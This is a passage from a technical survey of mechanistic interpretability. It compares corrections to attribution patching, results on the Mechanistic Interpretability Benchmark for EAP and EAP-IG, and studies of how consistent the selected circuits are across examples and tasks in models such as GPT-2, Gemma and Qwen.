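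On GPT-2 IOI, the one-step correction cut the error by a third but hardly changed the overall ranking of the 144 heads, with Kendall's τ going from 0.568 to 0.567. The improvement was in a few important heads. One head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the correction gave 0.404 and ranked it 12th. The correction also raised the share of the true top ten heads found from 80% to 90%.

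The ratio of the curvature term to the first estimate can also help identify large errors. This ratio is about 5 in the one-variable example and was 1.32 for the GPT-2 head. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The curvature has to come from the whole network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function and was almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

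### Measuring a few effects exactly

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) base their method, Guided-AP, on the observation that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components by estimated effect and exactly measures a small sample drawn evenly from across the range. It then adds the sample's median error to every estimate it doesn't check. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

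They tested the method on individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 of these neurons. The comparison method spent the same running time checking only the largest estimates. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average absolute error was:

| Model | IOI | Facts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
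| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The sample must be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings because those components were not typical.

This correction makes the estimated effects more accurate, but it can't improve the signed order of the unmeasured components because it adds the same number to each of their estimates. Both methods already found almost all of the ten largest effects, so the correction adds little for a researcher who only wants to find the most important neurons. It is more useful for estimating the effects of all of them accurately.

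A second version corrects for errors that recur across prompts. It measures some effects on calibration prompts, records each component's average error, and adds it to that component's average estimate on new prompts. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts. But it raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear improvement on subject-verb agreement. This version corrects each component separately, so it can change their ranking, but they found no clear gain in identifying the ten largest average effects. Where the correction helped, they projected that it would save more computation than the calibration used after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

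### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests

The tests so far compare estimates with exact single effects. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests sets of components. A set of components and edges that is supposed to carry out a task is called a circuit. The benchmark ranks edges by score, keeps a chosen share of them, and replaces what passes through all the others with values from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how much of the model's logit difference remains:

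$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CPR is the area under the resulting curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). CPR rewards finding edges that help the model, while CMD rewards reproducing the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

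The scores are used only to choose edges, so the benchmark tests their ranking and not their magnitudes. It tests the ranking indirectly, through the joint behaviour of the selected edges, except in one test on a small model with a known circuit, which checks directly whether the true edges rank above the others.

These are some of the CMD results from 2025:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Gemma-2-2B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions |
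|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs first on average for both measures, but its lead over plain EAP on CMD is narrow. Across the 11 combinations of model and task, it did better than EAP in four, worse in three and the same in four. Without the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B on IOI, EAP would have a slightly lower average CMD.

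Exact edge patching did best on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change.

A later result supports the first explanation. Zhang and Wang ran their five-step correction, which approximates exact single-edge effects, on the same model and task and got a CMD of 0.018. If single effects were the main problem, a good approximation to them should also have done badly. But the two sets of tests differ, since EAP scored 0.04 in Zhang and Wang's tests and 0.15 in the original.

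The five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both measures in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang completed. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG-inputs had the highest CPR, 3.29 against 2.15, and EAP had the lowest CMD. A CPR of 3.29 means the circuits' average faithfulness was over three times that of the full model, because the selection left out edges that worked against the right answer. These circuits perform the task well but do not describe how the whole model behaves.

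EAP-IG remains a common choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces gradients with relevance coefficients in the benchmark's EAP and EAP-IG methods. It also notes that the benchmark scores whole heads and MLP blocks, so the results may not carry over to individual neurons.

Some tasks may need exact patching. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, used activation patching because, in preliminary tests, EAP and similar approximations did not find circuits that reproduced enough of the model's behaviour.

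### How consistent the selected circuits are

A circuit can pass these tests on average even if the important components vary from one example to the next. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) looked for such variation in Gemma-2-2B on addition problems. Sun scored each of over 79,000 edges by the average effect of removing it and compared the rankings across 64 kinds of problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. At a rank correlation of 0.6, the problems fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers' lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Many edges probably have effects close to zero, so noise in their order could also lower the correlations.

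Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG and relevance patching on five models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components or neurons. The task's circuit contained those that appeared in at least half of the selections. They measured reuse, the share of a typical example's selection that belonged to the task's circuit. They also compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the loss when they removed another task's:

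| Unit and method | Median reuse | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Many of the components shared between tasks were MLP blocks, which may perform general computations that every task needs. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they left out most of the neurons that the method selected for any one example, as the knowledge-neuron filter may also do.

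The two scoring methods also disagreed about which components mattered, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same example. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number of components in either circuit. The EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the selected components more than changing the task did. At least one of the methods must rank the single-component effects inaccurately, because two accurate rankings would agree.
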